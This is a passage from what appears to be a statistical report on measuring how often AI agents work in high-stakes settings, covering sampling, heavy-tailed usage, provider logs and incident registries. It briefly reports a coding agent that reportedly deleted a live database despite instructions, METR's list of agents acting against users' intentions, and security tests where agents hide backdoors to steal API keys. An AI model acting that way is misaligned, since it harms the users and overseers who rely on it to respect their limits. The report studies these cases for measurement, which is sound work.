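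The even description is right for asking how many people rely on agents, but the uneven one matters for permissions, because when the tenth company decides what its agent may do, that decision applies to 91,000 calls. Anthropic's API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has not published how the calls are divided among them.

There is fairly good evidence that heavy users do more, run more agents at once and use auto-approval more often. None of these studies measured whether heavy users' agents can change anything valuable. For example, 17.0% of Copilot's tool calls ran a terminal command, but Liu and colleagues did not collect the commands.

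Heavy agentic use could be linked to either higher or lower stakes. An engineer who runs agents all day has more to gain from connecting them to the company's systems. But some of the most autonomous use may be in hobby projects. Copilot sessions averaged roughly 27 to 33 model calls at weekends and 22 to 28 on weekdays, and deep-loop users were more active at weekends. When the longest Claude Code turns became shorter after mid-January, Anthropic suggested that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

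The occupations of Comet's users don't suggest that the heaviest use is in the most sensitive fields. People in marketing and sales were 7.2% of users and made 10.5% of agentic queries, and students also made more queries than their share of users would predict. Health and human services workers were 4.9% of users but made 3.3% of the queries, and workers in finance and in public service and safety also made fewer than their share. This is weak evidence, because Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts and inferred occupations from what people asked. A user's occupation also doesn't show how sensitive a query is, since people in any field may use the browser for personal tasks, from planning a holiday to spending money.

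Scout is the clearest example that heavy use can come without broad permissions. About 92.5% of its tasks concerned direct patient care, where a mistake could do serious harm. But for power users and everyone else, Scout looks up information in one patient's record at a time and returns a written answer. A clinician who uses it fifty times a day has more answers to check than one who uses it once, but the system has no more power to act on its own.

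## What heavy users do to a frequency estimate

It matters a great deal whether heavy users' agents work in high-stakes contexts more often than other people's, because 1% of users can account for almost all the high-stakes sessions without changing the average user's rate much. Concentrated use also makes an estimate less precise than one would expect from the number of records.

### The user average and the session rate

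As an invented example, suppose that 99% of users each run 10 sessions a week, of which 0.1% are high-stakes, and the other 1% each run 500 sessions a week, of which 5% are high-stakes. The average of the users' individual rates is 99% × 0.1% + 1% × 5%, or about 0.15%. But the heavy users run about a third of all sessions and 96% of the high-stakes ones, so 1.74% of all sessions are high-stakes.

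The user average of 0.15% counts each person equally, while the session rate of 1.74% weights each person by their activity. The gap between them depends on the covariance of activity and rate, which is positive if heavier users have higher rates and negative if they have lower ones:

session rate = user average + (covariance of activity and rate) / (mean activity)

In the example, the covariance is 0.2377 and the mean activity is 14.9 sessions, so the second term is 1.595 percentage points. Adding this to 0.149% gives 1.744%. The formula is exact for any weights. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) applies it to cell volumes. Four cells with volumes of 70, 80, 100 and 110 have a mean volume of 90, but giving the largest cell four times the weight of each of the others raises the mean to 98.6.

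An equivalent form shows what makes the gap large:

gap = correlation of activity and rate × (standard deviation of activity / mean activity) × standard deviation of rates

The correlation in the example is 1 because there are only two kinds of user and the heavier kind has the higher rate. With the same spread in activity and rates but a correlation of 0.2, the gap between the session rate and the user average would be about 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.6. If the heavy users ran only hobby projects on disposable machines and had no high-stakes sessions, the session rate would be 0.07%, below the user average of 0.10%.

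The two averages can even have opposite signs if the quantity can be negative. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) describes a hypothetical teaching programme that raises scores by 1 point in big schools and lowers them by 2 in small ones, with equal numbers of each. The average effect per school is a loss of half a point, but the average effect per pupil is a gain if the big schools have more than twice as many pupils as the small ones.

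A calculation of expected harm that counts use in sessions requires the session rate. In the example, substituting the user average would understate the harm nearly twelvefold.

### Samples that miss the heavy users

A researcher who samples 100 of these users at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting no heavy users. The table shows what the researcher would estimate if each person's sessions matched their true rate.

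| Heavy users among the 100 | Probability | Estimated session rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.74% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.57% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3.1% or higher |

A researcher can't tell from a sample with no heavy users that anything is missing. Such a sample would typically have about one high-stakes session in 1,000, which gives a standard 95% interval with an upper limit of about 0.56%, far below the true 1.74%. A sample needs about 300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one heavy user.

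The estimates in the table also average only 1.41%, because the low results are further below the truth than the more common high results are above it. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) describes Midzuno's procedure, which corrects this bias. The researcher picks one user with probability proportional to their number of sessions and the other 99 at random. The estimates are then exactly right on average, but about a quarter of the samples would still contain no heavy user, so individual estimates would remain unreliable.

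### Why a million calls can be worth a few thousand

Calls from one customer tend to resemble each other. An agent that sends invoices makes many irreversible calls, while one that summarises documents makes almost none. The hundredth call from the invoicing agent therefore adds less information than the first call from a new customer.

The usual measure of this resemblance is the intracluster correlation, r. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* defines it as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are customers. It is 0 if all customers have the same rate, and 1 if each customer's calls are either all in the category or all outside it. With m calls from every customer,

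design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, so the margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent calls that would give an equally precise estimate.

Customers are rarely equal in size. For unequal clusters, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives

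design effect = 1 + ((CV² + 1) × mean calls per customer − 1) × r

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of calls per customer divided by their mean.

Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible shows how much heavy users can affect a frequency estimate. The 5,000 customers, the correlation of 0.05 and the CV of 5 in the table are assumptions.

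| Assumption | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin around 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent calls | 1 | 998,481 | ±0.017 points |
| 5,000 customers of equal size | 10.9 | about 91,000 | ±0.058 points |
| 5,000 customers with a CV of 5 | 261 | about 3,800 | ±0.28 points |

For such a rare category, even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences between customers. For example, it would result if 14% of customers each had 5.8% of their calls be irreversible and the rest had none. Real customers could easily differ more than that, since many build an agent for a single job.

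Collecting more calls from the same customers would hardly help. With ten million calls instead of one million, the effective sample size in the last row would rise from about 3,830 to 3,845. Only more customers or a more even spread of calls among them would raise it much.

The margin of ±0.017 points is still right for Anthropic's own API traffic in that period, if the labels are correct, because Anthropic drew the calls at random. This holds however unequal the customers were. The wider margins apply to claims about agent use in general, or about the next quarter, when the mix of customers may be different.

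The design effect for unequal clusters also assumes that large and small customers have similar rates. If they don't, it is better to treat the session rate as a ratio of two averages, high-stakes sessions per user and sessions per user. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) handles click-through rates on websites this way, because page views by the same person are not independent. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) covers the mathematics of such ratios. For a session rate R, the delta method gives

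standard error ≈ (standard deviation, across users, of [high-stakes sessions − R × sessions]) / (mean sessions × √number of users)

With 10,000 random users from the invented population, the margin around 1.74% is about ±0.22 percentage points. Treating their 149,000 sessions as independent would give a margin of ±0.07 points.

### When one customer dominates

The cluster bootstrap avoids these formulas. An analyst with records from 5,000 customers draws 5,000 customers at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw adds all of that customer's calls to a new dataset. The analyst recalculates the rate, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling whole customers preserves the similarity among each customer's calls, which resampling individual calls would lose.

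Resampling customers works well when no single customer has much effect on the overall rate. Suppose (with invented figures) that one customer makes 30% of all calls and 2% of its calls are high-stakes, while thousands of small customers average 0.29%. The overall rate is 0.8%. About 37% of the resampled datasets omit the large customer and give a rate near 0.29%. Another 37% include it once and give about 0.8%, and 18% include it twice and give about 1.08%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.29% to 1.25%. Its width depends almost entirely on how many times the large customer is drawn, even though the interval looks suitably cautious. The data contain no second customer of that size, so resampling can't show what rate another one would have.

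Such dominance may be realistic for API data. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, cites an estimate by the payments company Ramp that the top 1% of customers bring in 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a VentureBeat report that two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion in revenue that Anthropic reached in 2025. These figures are secondhand, and revenue is only a rough guide to the number of calls.

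If those two customers each made 12% of the calls in a sample, the effective sample size could not exceed

1 / (r × sum of squared customer shares) = 1 / (0.05 × (0.12² + 0.12²)) ≈ 700

however many calls the sample contained. The margin around 0.8% would be at least ±0.66 points. The CV would be about 12, so the assumed value of 5 may be too low.

At that level of concentration, even the ±0.66 is doubtful, because the factor of 1.96 in a 95% margin is valid only if the estimate follows a bell curve. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, prove that this holds in large samples only if the largest cluster's contribution is negligible. They tested 31 articles from two leading economics journals, and in 24 of them the data were inconsistent with a bell curve. They also prove that the standard forms of the cluster bootstrap fail under the same conditions.

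Very large clusters are common in other fields. Dey, Basak and Das (2024), in *Cross Sectional Regression with Cluster Dependence*, note that about half of all US corporations are in Delaware, which distorts studies that group companies by state. In the survey data they used from the Indian state of Tripura, the largest of 50 industries had 323 establishments, while the others averaged six. They show that with a few dominant clusters, a pooled estimate may not approach the true value, however much data there is.

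### Pareto and log-normal usage

Whether a larger sample solves the problem depends on how quickly very heavy users become rare. Two standard curves for heavy-tailed quantities give different answers. Under a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, the share of users above a level x is

share of users above x = (minimum / x)ᵃ

so each doubling of x divides the number of users above it by the same factor. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. Under a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of usage follows a bell curve, and each further doubling of x divides the number of users by a larger factor.

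A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if a is above 1 and a finite variance only if a is above 2. "Infinite variance" means that the sample variance, though always finite, keeps growing as more users enter the sample, because still heavier users keep appearing. A log-normal distribution always has a finite variance, though it can be very large.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a formula for concentration, which in the notation used here (its own exponent is a + 1) becomes

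share of usage by the top fraction P of users = P^((a − 1)/a)

Hollick reported that the top 10% of users at Cursor consumed nearly two thirds of tokens. If token use followed a Pareto distribution throughout, that share would imply an exponent of about 1.21 and therefore infinite variance. The top 1% would consume about 44% of all tokens, because the top tenth of the heaviest 10% would again use two thirds of that group's total. A log-normal distribution with the same top-10% share would give the top 1% a different share.

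| Group of users | Share of tokens if Pareto | Share of tokens if log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 44% | 27% |
| Next 9% | 22% | 40% |
| Next 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Bottom 50% | 11% | 4% |

Hollick's chart divides users into the same four groups, so we can test the two distributions directly against the height of its top-1% band. A height near 44% would favour the Pareto distribution, and one near 27% would favour the log-normal.

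A related figure from Cursor points towards the log-normal. Topoleski reports in *CFOs and the new economics of AI* that developers at the 99th percentile produced 46 times as many AI-assisted lines of code per day as the median active user. The Pareto distribution in the table implies a ratio of 25, and the log-normal implies 54. This is only suggestive, because lines per day may be distributed differently from tokens over four weeks.

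The Copilot data also fit a simple Pareto distribution poorly. Liu and colleagues found a median of 3.2 million prompt tokens per user and a 90th percentile of 38 million. A Pareto distribution through those two points would have an exponent of 0.65 and an infinite mean. A log-normal distribution through the same points implies that the top 10% of users consumed about 74% of prompt tokens and the top 1% about 35%.

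Even the log-normal may overstate the concentration. It implies a mean of about 21 million tokens per user, but the totals in Liu and colleagues' table give a mean of 14 million. (The total in their abstract is about twice as large, which would put the mean above 21 million, but their average per turn also implies a mean below 21 million.) A log-normal fitted to the median and a mean of 14 million attributes 67% of tokens to the top 10% of users and 27% to the top 1%. The estimate for the top 1% therefore changes by eight percentage points depending on which two summary figures the analyst fits.

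In another dataset, the log-normal fits much better than a power law. Viberank's *State of AI coding spend* (2026) covers 792 developers who submitted their usage to a public leaderboard, and it calls their spending "a textbook power law". The top 10% accounted for 51% of spending, so a Pareto distribution would give the top 1% about 26%. Their actual share was 14%. A log-normal fitted to the median and 90th percentile gives 49% for the top 10% and 14% for the top 1%. The developers chose to compete on a leaderboard, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary users, and the top 1% is only eight people.

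It is hard to tell from data alone whether a distribution follows a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 datasets that researchers had thought might follow power laws. They found a power law plausible for 17, but could rule out a log-normal for only one of the 24. In samples of 100 simulated values, they could not reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal or even from an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail. A common test for a power law is whether the data form a roughly straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but this is not enough to establish one.

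One of their datasets counts the calls that 51 million telephone customers received in a day, which makes it a useful comparison for AI usage. The best-fitting power law for the busiest numbers had an exponent of about 1.09 in the notation used here, but a version with a cut-off, in which the largest values become rare more quickly, fitted clearly better. AI use probably has a cut-off too, since providers limit accounts and have finite computing capacity. A cut-off makes the variance finite, but a sample may need to be enormous before that helps.

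The choice of curve affects precision even without extrapolation beyond the heaviest user on record. If usage is Pareto with an exponent of 1.21, the heaviest user in a sample ten times as large has nearly seven times the usage. Halving the error in average usage then takes about 50 times as many users, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. Chiang and colleagues calculate that a nominal 95% interval misses the true value 8.7% of the time with an exponent of 1.5 and 25% of the time with an exponent of 1.25.

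The log-normal distributions fitted to Cursor and Copilot have a CV between about 4 and 6. The assumed CV of 5 is therefore reasonable for individual users of a coding tool, though usage is probably more unequal among API customers that resell access to thousands of people. With log-normal usage, larger samples reduce the error at the usual rate once they include enough of the heaviest users.

### Better standard errors and their limits

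Grouping calls by customer when calculating the standard error is good practice, but it does not fix infinite variance. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) argues that one extreme value dominates the total of whichever cluster contains it. Switching to larger clusters, such as industries instead of companies, does not remove that value.

Giving every customer equal weight largely removes the problem. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, simulated data with 50 clusters and a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. With the heaviest-tailed cluster sizes, the usual method gave a false positive 27% of the time, compared with 7% when clusters had equal weight. Dey and colleagues also recommend averaging within each cluster first.

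For a frequency estimate, however, weighting users equally gives the average of users' individual rates instead of the rate across all sessions. This does no harm if all users have the same underlying rate. In the invented population, it would replace the session rate of 1.74% with a user average of 0.15%, which is more stable but measures something different.

Chiang and colleagues' subsampling method keeps the original estimate. The analyst recalculates it on many smaller random sets of customers and replaces the factor of 1.96 with a value based on the spread of the results. The method works when the exponent is above 1, which would include Cursor's 1.21, but not when cluster sizes are as unequal as those of cities, where the exponent is about 1.

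### Recording every top user

A provider that can rank its users by activity can avoid much of the difficulty by including all the heaviest users and sampling only the rest. Survey statisticians call this certainty sampling.

Suppose the invented population has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are heavy. A random sample of 2,000 users would contain about 20 heavy ones and give a margin of about ±0.50 points around 1.74%. A provider could instead include all 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 random light users, and label ten sessions from each. It would then combine the two groups' rates in proportion to their total sessions:

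0.336 × 5% + 0.664 × 0.1% = 1.74%

The margin falls to about ±0.15 points, even though the provider labels 20,000 sessions instead of roughly 30,000. If it labelled every session of the heavy users, only the light users would contribute sampling error, and the margin would be about ±0.04 points.

The provider needs to rank users by the unit it is estimating, using more than one day of data. Even a complete record of this month's top users doesn't show who the top users will be next month, so the small margin applies only to the period the record covers.

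Once a provider has the data, publishing both the user average and the session rate takes almost no extra work. If the user average is 0.15% and the session rate is 1.74%, readers can tell that high-stakes use is concentrated among heavy users. If the two rates are close, activity and stakes are nearly uncorrelated, although a few large customers may still make both figures imprecise.

It also helps to show how much the estimate depends on individual accounts. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, advises suspicion of results that depend heavily on very few clusters. The simplest check is to remove each of the largest accounts in turn and recalculate. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) does this for an estimated effect on prices, using 72 clusters of similar size. The estimate is −0.0147 with all clusters included, but dropping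 a single cluster can change it to between −0.0176 and −0.0107. Removing one customer can change an estimate much more when customers differ in size. In the example with one dominant customer, removing that customer reduces the rate from 0.8% to 0.29%.

The lower figure should accompany the full estimate, not replace it. In the invented population, an analyst who discarded the heaviest 1% of users as outliers would report a steady 0.1% but exclude 96% of the high-stakes sessions.

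## What one provider's records leave out

Even a complete record of one provider's heaviest users covers only that provider. Estimates of all AI use must also include people who chose a competitor, traffic the provider handled but did not keep, and models that run without any provider. In the invented month of one billion turns, 0.8% of turns outside the provider's logs were high-stakes, compared with 0.3% of those inside. In reality, high-stakes turns could be more or less common outside the logs than inside them, and the difference probably varies between providers.

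### Who uses which product

Customers choose providers partly by task and price, and both are related to stakes. A company that sorts millions of support tickets will probably use the cheapest model that works well enough, while one that lets an agent change a payment system has more reason to pay for the most capable model. If so, logs from expensive models overstate how common high-stakes contexts are, and logs from cheap models understate it.

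Products also differ in how much people delegate to them. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, rated the autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, its more general agent. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain it.

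Default permissions may affect how much autonomy a product's records show. A product that asks for approval before every command will record less autonomy than one that asks only before risky commands, even if the user and the task are the same. Records from one product can therefore be a poor guide even to the rest of the same company's traffic.

### Traffic that leaves no record

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs leave out a non-random part of its API traffic. By default, the logs keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but customers can apply for Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which exclude their content. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in a particular region outside the United States generally have to use one of the two, though in Europe they can also choose newer arrangements that retain some content.

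According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Under a zero-retention agreement, it stores nothing after returning the response, unless the law requires it or Anthropic suspects misuse. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, so what survives from these customers is mostly content that looked suspicious.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the features that qualify for zero retention include tools that run on the customer's own machines, such as those for running commands, editing files and controlling a computer. Agents that Anthropic hosts and code that runs in its containers do not qualify. This makes high-stakes use harder to count, because an agent with direct access to a company's live systems may leave no record, while one that runs code in an isolated container does.

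Customers who ask for zero retention probably do more sensitive work than average. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes customers who handle financial records and health data, and notes that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations. Neither company's retention rules give the share of traffic they exempt.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's data retention policies diverged in 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that since 9 June, customers have had to accept 30-day retention to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their zero-retention agreements still apply to other models. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, which checks related interactions for misuse and sends the company only the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI now lists it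 as an option for customers who provide their own storage.

Anthropic's rule closes part of the gap for its newest models, but the company retains the data for safety work, and staff can read conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. OpenAI's system could count alerts, but without the content the company can't check how many are false. Alerts about misuse would also miss most high-stakes contexts, such as an agent updating a payment system with its owner's permission.

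Some Claude traffic never reaches Anthropic's own records. Anthropic processes the data from its own API and from some cloud services, but Amazon processes the data from Bedrock, and Google processes the data from the version of Claude it manages. The "first-party API" data in Anthropic's Economic Index reports covers only traffic routed directly through Anthropic. A business that already runs its live systems on Amazon's or Google's cloud may well buy Claude there too, and its agents would then be missing from those reports.

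Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, in which case no provider receives the requests. A bank that can't send customer data outside its network has good reason to do this, but so does a hobbyist who wants to avoid fees. It is therefore hard to guess whether the missing use is more or less risky than average.

AI companies' own staff may also be missing, though OpenAI's Codex figures show they can be very heavy users. Anthropic based its risk scores on the public API and reported on its staff's use of Claude Code separately. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't show which systems the agents could change, which at an AI company might include those that train or run models for millions of people.

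Anthropic's figures on how long Claude Code works without stopping come from interactive sessions, so they would probably leave out an overnight payment job started by a script.

### How far apart the sources are

Stein compared the kinds of work in several datasets by matching each to the US government's occupational groups. "Computer and mathematical" work here is mostly programming.

| Source | Period | Unit | Computer and mathematical | Office and administrative | Arts, design and entertainment |
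|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot (chatbot) | Jan–Sept 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| Comet | July–Oct 2025 | Queries | 30.4% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude.ai | Nov 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude API | Nov 2025 | API records | 51.7% | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| OpenRouter | May–Nov 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Public agent tools | Nov 2024–Feb 2026 | Published tools | 65.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
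| Public agent tools | Nov 2024–Feb 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The Claude.ai and Claude API samples both come from the same company and the same month, November 2025, and use the same occupational groups. The gap of nearly 16 percentage points between them therefore mostly reflects what people use each product for.

Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its Economic Index, gives slightly lower figures for the same month, 34% for Claude.ai and 46% for the API, a gap of 12 points. Dropping the records that match no occupation (roughly 6% of conversations and 11% of API records) and rescaling the rest to 100% would produce Stein's higher numbers.

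Samples taken a few months apart can differ by several percentage points. The share of Claude.ai conversations about computing fell from 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November, while the same share for the API rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that coding was still moving from Claude.ai to the API in February. These changes are far too small to explain a range from 36% to 92%.

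The unit of measurement, records or tokens, matters more. Computing made up 51.7% of Claude API records and 58% of OpenRouter tokens, but the two figures would agree if computing requests used 29% more tokens on average than other requests. Claude.ai's 36% would match OpenRouter's 58% if computing requests used about 2.5 times as many tokens as other requests. Both ratios are plausible, since coding requests often include long files.

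For the agent tools, changing only the counting method moves the share from 65.8% to 92.0%. The higher figure also depends heavily on a few products. On NPM, one of the two package registries that supplied the download counts, the top 1% of servers (the packages that contain the tools) accounted for 79.3% of downloads, so mislabelling a few of them could change the result. When Stein checked the figures against Smithery, a registry that counts uses instead of downloads, the IT share was 80%, compared with 90% of downloads. The study's appendix gives lower Smithery figures, 65% and 75%.

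Differences in classification have a large effect on some rows. OpenRouter's 21.5% for arts and entertainment includes 17 percentage points of roleplay, without which it would be 4.5%, close to Comet's share. Bing Copilot's 6.5% for computing is low partly because its scheme spreads generic activities across many occupations. The scheme also affects the figures for a single product. Computing and IT make up 53% of Claude.ai use when Stein sorts it by type of task but 44% when it is sorted by occupation, apparently in the same data from early 2025.

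The difference in units is less likely to explain the gap in office work, which made up 15.1% of requests on the Claude API and 3.0% of tokens on OpenRouter. Office requests would need to use about a sixth as many tokens as other requests to produce the whole gap. Customers of the two services probably do different work, although OpenRouter's original categories don't match occupations well enough to be sure.

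The mix of work affects how often high-stakes contexts occur. If 0.2% of computing work and 1% of all other work were high-stakes everywhere (these rates are invented), the overall frequency would be 0.71% with Claude.ai's mix, 0.59% with the Claude API's, 0.54% with OpenRouter's and 0.26% with the mix in tool downloads. The highest is 2.7 times the lowest, though only the mix differs. In reality, the rates within each kind of work probably differ between providers too.

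### Counting tools across providers

Stein's own data, which don't depend on one provider's logs, cover tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. A developer publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding an event.

Stein found 73,338 possible servers on GitHub and Smithery. He removed duplicates, servers that nobody had starred and entries without clearly defined tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool by whether it lets an agent perceive, reason or act. It also matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET by choosing a broad field, then a narrower group, then a single task. Human labellers agreed with 81% of the labels for perceiving, reasoning or acting and 74% of the broad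 fields. Stein considers the narrower matches less reliable.

Each tool's measure of stakes is the O\*NET score of the occupation whose task it was matched to, so a tool matched to the wrong task can get the wrong score.

Most action tools belonged to occupations with medium scores, such as computer systems administration. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. Tools in high-stakes occupations typically handled the less serious steps. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

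The measure suits general-purpose tools least, since an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or to transfer money.

Stein also directly counted the servers that could execute payments, a clearly consequential ability. By February 2026 there were 1,578, about 8% of the total. Agents can therefore easily get this permission, but the count doesn't show how often they have it, let alone how often they use it without supervision.

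Downloads measure installations instead of calls. A company that installs a server afresh on every new virtual machine adds a download each time, while cached copies, remotely hosted servers and ready-made connectors in Claude.ai add none. Stein also assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once, which gives a server with 30 tools 30 times the weight of a server with one. Stein acknowledges that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

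Private servers are a more serious omission. Companies build MCP servers for their own systems and never publish them, and the overnight payment agent would probably use one of these.

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, has the same gap despite covering far more tools. Cohere gathered 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers from seven public directories in May 2026. Its dataset is larger than Stein's partly because Cohere used more directories and collected the data later, and perhaps also because Stein excluded servers without a star. Both studies found that computing dominates, though Cohere's finding covers only the tools it could match to an occupation.

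Cohere asked whether each tool could carry out a whole occupational task, and found that only 2.6% could. Stein matched nearly every tool to its closest task, so the two studies' results differ mainly because they used different tests. Cohere's test doesn't measure stakes, since a tool that transfers money might fail it because the transfer is only one step of an accountant's task.

Cohere's count of about 18,000 matching tools is a minimum, because its data can only miss tools. Cohere also describes their 2.6% share as a floor, but it may not be one. Adding private tools would also increase the total, so the share would rise only if private tools carry out whole tasks more often than public ones. Cohere thinks they may, because companies often build them for back-office work of the kind that occupational databases describe.

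Both datasets measure what is available, not what agents do. Stein compared methods of monitoring agents and gave an unqualified "yes" for covering high-stakes use only to interviews and surveys of regulated companies. Stein expects that providers don't monitor the highest-stakes uses.

### Small clusters and safety tests

To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any cluster of tool calls that has too few distinct calls or comes from too few customers. This affects rare contexts much more than common ones, because tasks that only a few customers perform don't appear in its chart of risk and autonomy. Even thousands of autonomous payments in the sample could be missing from the chart if a single company made them all.

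Suppose the minimum is ten customers (an invented figure), and each customer doing a certain kind of work has a small, independent chance of entering the sample. If the sample contains five such customers on average, the cluster has about a 3% chance of reaching the minimum. If it contains 20 on average, the chance is 99.5%. Work that is four times as widespread is therefore about 30 times as likely to appear.

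Suppressing clusters needn't affect overall figures such as the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible, because a provider can calculate those figures from individual calls. The provider could also pool the suppressed clusters and publish how many of their calls had each risk score, without revealing what any customer was doing.

Safety tests cause the opposite error by adding cases that are not real. Companies test agents by giving them opportunities to steal passwords or misuse their access, and the resulting tool calls can look like genuine ones. Among the clusters Anthropic lists, the one with the highest average risk involved hiding backdoors in software to steal API keys. It averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that several of its riskiest clusters are security evaluations, but it could not separate tests from real use.

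A small number of tests can greatly distort the measured frequency of a rare category. Suppose a sample of one million calls includes 1,000 tests, 700 of which look high-stakes, and 300 of the other 999,000 calls are high-stakes. The apparent frequency is then 0.1%, more than three times the true frequency of 0.03%. The same tests could change the share of a common category, such as software work, by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

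The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. Many customers may run similar security tests, which would help clusters of those tests meet the privacy minimum, but an unusual real deployment at one company would not meet it. The high-risk clusters that remain visible could then be mostly tests.

### Incident reports

Incident collections include some cases that usage data miss, but they don't show how often such cases occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and 2026. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Such a case shows that high-stakes contexts exist and what they can look like. But the registry doesn't count the deployments or runs in which nothing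 went wrong, and Kumar and colleagues state that it can't be used to estimate failure rates.

The number of published incidents is the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that become public. In the invented month with 40 harmful events, two would become public if that share were 5%, the same number as if there were only four harmful events and half became public. The incident count alone can't be used to tell these cases apart, or to tell whether high-stakes contexts are frequent or the rate of harm within them is high. An agent that updates a payment system every night for a year without a mistake adds at least 365 high-stakes turns and no incidents.

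The registry's percentages are also misleading as measures of risk. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, but this mostly reflects how the cases became public. Among failures without an attacker, 87 of 92 involved real harm, compared with 2 of 199 vulnerabilities that researchers or companies disclosed responsibly. If security researchers published more vulnerabilities, the percentage would fall even if agents did no less harm.

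Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with systems that ask for approval. This gap is weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it appears, because the records of approval-based systems are nearly all vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. Only two describe an attack in the wild or a failure without an attacker.

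Smaller collections depend even more on who chooses to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have no public cases on the list, however often its agents misbehaved.

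## Weighting and bounds for unobserved use

The overall frequency of high-stakes contexts is an average of every provider's rate, with each provider weighted by its share of use. A provider that publishes nothing counts for as much in that average as an equally large one that publishes everything. If records cover a share c of all use and show a rate r, and the rest of use has a rate u, then

overall rate = c × r + (1 − c) × u

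In the invented month of one billion turns, this is 80% × 0.3% + 20% × 0.8% = 0.4%. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds regardless of why r and u differ.

An outside analyst usually knows c only roughly and doesn't know u at all. An error in c changes the overall rate only a little when the two rates are similar. If the provider's share were 70% instead of 80%, the overall rate would be 0.45% instead of 0.40%. The share must also be in the same unit as the rates. OpenRouter's 2% of world consumption is a share of tokens, and its share of turns could be quite different. An error in u can change the overall rate much more, because u could be almost anything. If u were 8% instead of 0.8%, the overall rate would be 1.84%.

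### Post-stratification

Post-stratification corrects a sample whose mix of work differs from that of the target population. The analyst divides all use into cells, such as finance work done through an API. Each cell's rate comes from the sample, but its weight is its share of the target population:

overall rate = sum over all cells of (cell's share of all use × cell's rate in the sample)

The table shows 100,000 labelled turns from one provider. All the figures are invented.

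| Sector and product | Turns sampled | High-stakes turns | Rate | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, coding app | 70,000 | 70 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Software, API | 24,000 | 96 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Finance, coding app | 5,500 | 11 | 0.2% | 15% |
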